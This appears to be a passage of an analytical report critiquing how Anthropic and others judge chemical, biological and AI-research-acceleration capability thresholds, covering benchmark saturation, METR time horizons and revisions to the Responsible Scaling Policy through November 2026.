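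Stein-Perlman also doubted that the companies had brought out their models' full ability. The clearest example comes from cybersecurity, where other researchers repeated some of Meta's tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set of tasks from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted Meta's conclusion that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's low scores did not justify that conclusion.

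Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, later scored that spring's reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 models against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. One of those seven was giving concrete conditions for reversing the verdict. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test and OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither had told readers which combination of results would change the conclusion.

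All three scorers had helped to write STREAM. All three reports came out before it did, so the marks don't show companies ignoring a standard they knew about. The sample was small and favoured companies that already disclosed more than most. But the scoring matches Stein-Perlman's independent reading on the missing conditions.

Reed and colleagues also added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart, which had none, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison favored the model on one test, because the experts had taken a harder version.

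On the same test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the answer format can determine how informative a score is. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio required the models to select every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Experts average about 22% on this harder version, so by early 2025 a rule-out score set at the expert level could no longer have ruled out the capability in either model.

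### From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 had a series of AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, required stronger safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the safety report for the Claude 4 models, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give such help, so it released the model under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic did this without having shown that the model had the ability, which put the burden of proof on the claim that it did not.

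Anthropic judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic kept pointing out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which doesn't show that it was weak enough to be below the threshold. When writing about an earlier model, Anthropic had also said that LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, was saturated (models scored too high for it to distinguish them) and no longer a valid rule-out test. In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic wrote that its models were below the threshold but did not repeat this warning.

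By 2026 most of the older tests had the same problem. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026 that puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. The 2026 reports use two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background produce and use known weapons. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

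Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives a mark for "notable capability" on each automated test:

| Automated test | Relevant level | Mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
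| Genetic design and screening | CB-1 | 10 of 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
| Sequence modelling and design | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above the mark |
| Predicting the behaviour of new sequences | CB-2 | Score of a specialised AI model | Above the mark |

The model passed five of the six marks. It missed the one for a test that Anthropic plans to drop because it doubts that the scores mean much in practice. Some of the margins are too small to be good evidence. On the first task, for example, the model scored 0.81 against a mark of 0.80. When Anthropic updated the software for the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5 dropped from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order.

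None of this affected the decision for CB-1. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be fully confident whether the model had crossed the threshold, and treated the model as if it had, as it did with earlier models. This follows the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4.

Anthropic concluded that the model lacked the CB-2 ability, even though it had passed the marks on both relevant tests. Anthropic had described these tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so a pass did not commit it to any conclusion. It had also found new ways of scoring the sequence design test that separated recent models better. Critics should welcome its decision to keep the old marks on the old scores and use the new scores only for description.

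### The evidence that decided CB-2

Because the automated tests could no longer rule out CB-2, the verdict depended on exercises with people. An outside review published by MCNAIR also noted that the judgement depended on human-intensive evaluations.

In one exercise, experts worked with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Because Anthropic fixed the scale beforehand, a 4 could have served as a rule-in score, but the report does not specify how many 4s, from how many experts, would have changed the verdict.

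Another exercise tested whether biologists without specialist knowledge could match specialists if they had the model and a partner skilled in using it. Five teams, two of which included specialists in plant disease, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have done the task without the model.

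Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. That seems to count in favour of CB-2, but five teams are too few to show much either way. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, so the exercise could not have shown a specialist advantage at the usual 5% level.

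What decided the matter was a list of four weaknesses that Anthropic called disqualifying:

- The model rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new, and kept returning to the same design.
- Its strategic judgement was poor. It accepted whatever framing the user gave it and was too optimistic until someone challenged it.
- It sometimes misreported what published studies had found.
- It gave unhedged guesses as estimates and made plans that ignored practical limits.

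This is still a rule-out argument. A model would need both good ideas and sound judgement to replace a world-leading specialist, so lacking either rules it out. The inference is valid if the people using the model can't make up for what it lacks. Anthropic reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A well-resourced team might well include people who can challenge the model, so how far its weaknesses disqualify it depends on how much expertise the team already has.

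Anthropic disclosed that the experts mostly used an earlier helpful-only version, and it suspects that the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version than in the final model. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but accepted that the difference made its assessment somewhat less certain.

### Whether Anthropic named the weaknesses before testing

Anthropic had already considered the first two of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses disqualifying in Mythos 5. It added the other two after the experts' work with Mythos 5.1 revealed them. Those two may be good reasons to disqualify the model, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would have to overcome them.

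Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, partly because it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. All four weaknesses were public by then, although Anthropic may have started testing Opus 5.5 before it published them.

The weaknesses were on record before the Opus 5.5 verdict, but that record did not specify what observation would refute the verdict. Anthropic did not say how often a model must produce a new idea before "rarely" stops applying, or whether one remaining weakness is enough to rule out CB-2. If one is enough, and each round of testing can add more, a model could improve a great deal without ever reaching CB-2. Behe's test had a similar gap, since he never defined a system "equally complex" to a flagellum. That gap made a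 claim about the past harder to refute, whereas Anthropic's affects which safeguards the company thinks it needs.

The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to company policies, the earlier wording concerned helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording concerns whether a model can stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this change a clarification and made it before releasing Mythos 5. It called its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. That admission is compatible with the new wording but would have been harder to reconcile with the old one, if the record describes it correctly. Anthropic could show whether the change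 affected its verdicts by publishing how it would have classified its recent models under each version.

In practice, the CB-2 verdict had less effect than the label suggests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 broader biological safeguards than it had given weaker models, although it had not placed any of the three at CB-2. This limits the harm if the verdict is wrong, but it also means that part of the company's response no longer depends on the threshold, so outsiders can't tell from the policy alone which safeguards the next model will get.

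### Judgement or registration

Companies have reasons to rely on judgement. A cut-off on a saturated test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones, and a new test may have no track record to base a cut-off on. Anthropic also argues that short automated tests can miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive. It expects its methods to change as models gain new abilities and people use them in new ways, and a rigid rule could force it to ignore an important new finding.

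Some details also need to stay secret, because a full account of what a model got right could help an attacker, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models. McCaslin and colleagues let companies withhold sensitive details if an independent body sees them and confirms in the report that it has done so. The same arrangement would work for cut-offs. A government institute could hold the dated list of conditions and, after the tests, confirm whether the company had met them.

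In response to the argument about changing evidence, Reed and colleagues ask for less than a binding rule. They want companies to register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk, but companies could still revise their interpretation if they learned something new. This is a weak commitment by Popper's standard, because a company can keep its conclusion after the registered result occurs. But the company would have to explain publicly why it changed its interpretation, and readers could judge whether the explanation was ad hoc, which is clearly better than their not knowing that the interpretation had changed.

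Saturation explains why a company can't use an old test to show that an ability is absent, but it isn't evidence that the ability is absent. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that earlier 2026 model under ASL-3, but wrote that the process behind such decisions "is breaking down" and was not on track to get the next ones reliably right.

Anthropic could make its list of weaknesses testable without publishing anything dangerous. To test the first weakness, it could have the next model propose 100 solutions to harmless research problems and mix them with proposals from leading specialists. Outside reviewers who didn't know who had written each proposal would mark which ideas were new and worth pursuing. The specialists' proposals would be a positive control.

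Suppose Anthropic decided that a rate of 25% would remove weak ideation from the list. Assuming the ideas were independent, it could rule out that rate at 95% confidence only if the reviewers marked 17 or fewer of the 100 ideas as new. If they marked 18 or more, Anthropic would have to stop citing this weakness as a reason for denying CB-2, or run a larger test under a rule it had fixed beforehand. If the reviewers noticed another failing, Anthropic could add it to the list for the next model, with its own measure and cut-off.

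## The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems take over much of AI research, each generation of models may arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to test it. Anthropic added a threshold for this ability to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. It reworded the threshold several times as its models got closer, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold.

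### How the wording changed

In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic instead had to make a case that each model was far enough below the threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer because nobody could say confidently how large it should be. Readers could no longer compare a score with a number Anthropic had set earlier, though they could still judge the argument behind a verdict.

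In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy split the threshold into two levels, and version 2.2 left both unchanged. Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. The last column of this table lists what each wording implies.

| Version | What would meet the threshold | A result that would show it had not been met |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, lower level (May 2025) | Models can fully automate entry-level AI research work | Models reliably fail at a routine part of a junior researcher's job |
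| 2.2, higher level (May 2025) | Models dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which combines growth in computation with better algorithms | Effective scaling stays near its earlier pace |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | A year's gain on an agreed index is well under twice the average for 2018–2024 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, plausibly because of automated research | The pace is clearly less than twice a rate that nobody can observe |
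| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, and progress is also twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | The pace is clearly less than twice the fastest earlier one |

Under versions 3.1 and 3.4, models would also meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. One essential job that no model can do would show that this condition isn't met.

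Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that "compress two years" could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic replied that it meant the rate. In its example, computation and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of nine times. A year at double the rate would bring a gain of 81 times, because the gains multiply:

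$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\log(\text{this year's gain})}{\log(\text{a normal year's gain})} = \frac{\log 81}{\log 9} = 2$$

If computation still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to make up the rest, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling algorithmic progress alone would accelerate overall progress by a factor of only 1.5, so the reading that Anthropic chose is much harder to satisfy.

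Anthropic described this as a clarification, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also replaced the historical baseline with an estimate of how fast AI would be improving without AI's help. The changelog lists "some substantive changes". Anyone can study progress from 2018 to 2024, but the new baseline depends on Anthropic's own models of a world without AI research assistants.

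Version 3.4 brought back a historical comparison alongside the hypothetical one. Suppose an index of AI ability rose by at most 10 points a year before AI helped with research. It now rises by 13 points a year, but would rise by only 6 without that help. This meets version 3.1's requirement that AI double the pace, but version 3.4 also requires the pace to be double the old maximum of 10, and it is only 1.3 times as high. Anthropic made the change with such cases in mind, because it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development. It argued that a steady or slowing pace need not lead there. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

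The historical comparison makes it easier to check a claim that the threshold has not been met, but version 3.4 does not specify which index to use, how long the faster pace must last, or how much error to allow. Anthropic may also declare the threshold met if it merely expects a doubling.

### Ruling out the threshold for Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026, while version 2.2 was in force, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

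One routine duty beyond the model's ability should be enough to rule out "fully automate", but someone has to decide whether a failure shows a lack of ability. A new employee gets weeks of explanation from colleagues, and a model that fails without that help might succeed with it.

Crossing the lower level would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. The report made the doubtful verdict matter less, much as Anthropic's extra safeguards did in the case of biological weapons.

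Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the old thresholds and dropped the one based on an entry-level researcher, which Anthropic's models had nearly reached. Version 3.0 does have a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage, the main danger that Anthropic had associated with the entry-level threshold.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how much technical work AI can do is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to the results predicts that the agent will succeed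 half the time. The curve is logistic, and if it depends on the logarithm of human time, it has this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

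Repeated attempts at the same task add little information here too. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third and failed in all six on another third. For those tasks, METR would have got the same result from a single run.

The estimate becomes very uncertain once a model can solve most of the longest tasks, because the 50% point then lies beyond the data. As an invented example, suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people 16 hours, there are ten of them, and $\beta$ is known to be 1. Using only those ten tasks, the estimated horizon would be:

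| 16-hour tasks solved | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 11 hours |
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 24 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 64 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 144 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No upper limit |

Near the middle of the table, one more success adds a few hours, but going from eight successes to nine adds more than three days. In practice, METR also has to estimate $\beta$, which widens the interval further.

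This had become a practical problem by early 2026. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, so it had to build harder ones. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The task suite could not have shown whether the model was above or below a threshold of, say, 40 hours.

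The times humans take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for this in a reanalysis, which widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better evidence about the pace of progress than any single horizon is about a model's ability. However, METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

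Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal amounts of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Someone counting doublings could have reported a burst of progress when models had only crossed an easy part of the scale.

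### The November update

METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

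Tasks of this length are expensive to calibrate. If three experts each spend 40 hours on one task, METR pays for 120 hours of work for one data point, and gets less data if any of them gives up. Estimating how long the task would take is cheaper, but running the model more times won't reduce the error in that estimate. And if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a suite with tasks up to four times as long as the current horizon will cover it for only a little over seven months.

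The other difficulty is that a computer can check whether code works but not whether a research idea is good. METR therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

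These results are good evidence against the claim that public models could replace a whole research staff, because designing evaluations is part of the work. They do not show that AI has failed to speed up research, because a company could work much faster by leaving the ideas to people and the programming to AI.

The gap between AI performance on tidy tasks and on ordinary work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because the comparison relies on converting other benchmark scores into METR's units, but only an enormous conversion error would remove the gap.

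### Whether the pace had doubled

The threshold in Version 3.4 depends on the speed of progress, which Anthropic measures with AECI, its own index of benchmark scores. In August 2026, Anthropic claimed publicly in its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version that Anthropic gave METR. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

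That criticism is fair. An estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold, but it is evidence that the true value is also below it only if the error is tiny. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

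In September, between the report and the review, Anthropic released the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The card gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is a lower bound, but a claim that the capability is absent needs an upper bound below two. Later estimates were higher, at about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model and 1.9 in METR's study, which included unreleased models.

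That study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the main finding was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

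An interval that wide cannot show whether the true value is above or below two. If the best estimate stayed at 1.9, the interval would have to be about eight times narrower (on a logarithmic scale) to exclude two. Random error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so this would take more than 60 times as many independent data points, and no company releases models fast enough to provide them.

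In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 index points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year, and a doubling would require 30.5. The recent trend would then fall short of the threshold by only 1.5 points a year. Some of Anthropic's unreleased models differed by slightly more than 1.5 points from public models that dprkay believes came from the same initial training.

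The shape of the trend is also uncertain. dprkay found that METR's data fit fairly well if progress jumped once with the first Mythos model and then continued at 1.63 times its earlier slope. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump followed by a steeper slope would leave the sustained pace well below double the earlier one. Data from more models will help distinguish these explanations, because a single jump has less effect on the average pace as the trend gets longer.

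A different index could give a different answer. Newsroom America says the horizon in METR's original chart doubles every four months, and the November figure is 3.6 months. If both are right, progress on that scale has sped up by only about 11%. The two measures cover different models, since METR's chart includes public models from all the leading developers, but the contrast shows why Anthropic needed to name its index in the policy.

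The threshold also requires a plausible link to automated research. METR's evidence on this was not decisive (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), rather than from extra research effort. If that share were large, the pace could double without AI being the main cause. But the threshold requires only a plausible link, and Davidson does not dispute that AI contributed much of the speed-up.

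In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) applied the wording of version 3.4 to the published report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, so the dispute was no longer about what the definition meant. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

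Zinner is right that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A measured doubling that Anthropic could trace to Mythos 5.2 would refute the first statement. Only the pace of later progress can refute the second, and only if someone sets a date by which the doubling should be visible.

### Matching a human invention

A much narrower test would avoid most of these difficulties. Evaluators could choose a recent training method that human researchers invented and the model has not seen, then ask the model to develop one that is as good. If the model's method produced the same gain, it would refute the claim that AI cannot yet do this kind of research. Suppose the human method raises a benchmark score by 20 points and the model's best method raises it by two. The model has then achieved 10% of the human method's gain,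 and the claim stands.

The result would not depend on an estimate of what would have happened without AI, and moderate noise could not change the verdict on a score so far below 100%. But one method is a small sample of AI research, and inventing a method involves choosing a problem as well as solving it. The result would also be weak evidence about the overall pace of research, because a model that cannot invent a good method may still run the experiments for someone who can.

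A newer model might already know of the human method from its training data. A full success would then no longer refute the absence claim, because the model might only have remembered the answer. A failure would be stronger evidence for the claim, because the model would have fallen short even with a hint. A higher score than an older model's would not show how much better the newer model had become at inventing methods.

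A test like this stops being valid once developers train models on text that describes the answer. Evaluators would need a supply of methods that researchers had finished but not published, and would have to run each test before the method was published. Companies have many unpublished methods, but they also have commercial reasons not to share them with outsiders.

### Correction or a moved line

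A critic could reasonably suspect that Anthropic made two of its revisions because it expected its models to cross the thresholds. It removed the entry-level threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule that threshold out. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date of the models that METR thinks may have crossed the threshold. That revision could only postpone a crossing, because any pace that satisfies version 3.4 also satisfies version 3.1, but not vice versa.

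The record also supports a more generous reading. Anthropic published each new version with an explanation. The wording of version 3.0 was ambiguous, and readers noticed. The July change fits the threshold's stated purpose, and it is acceptable by Popper's rule because it added a comparison with past progress that outsiders can check and that could go against the company.

The best evidence for this reading is that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November. Estimates were around 1.9 and its newest model had fallen short in a system card, so it could have spent months defending another claim that the threshold had not been met. If Anthropic had rewritten the rule in July to avoid declaring the threshold met, it would have had little reason to declare it met in November.

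The November announcement is weaker evidence about the February rewrite because the rewrite greatly reduced what Anthropic must do when a model crosses the threshold. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under version 3, it sets itself public goals for security and monitoring, and it must get an outside review when a risk report on models past the threshold has significant redactions. It promises to delay development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic's reason, which may be correct, was that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead.
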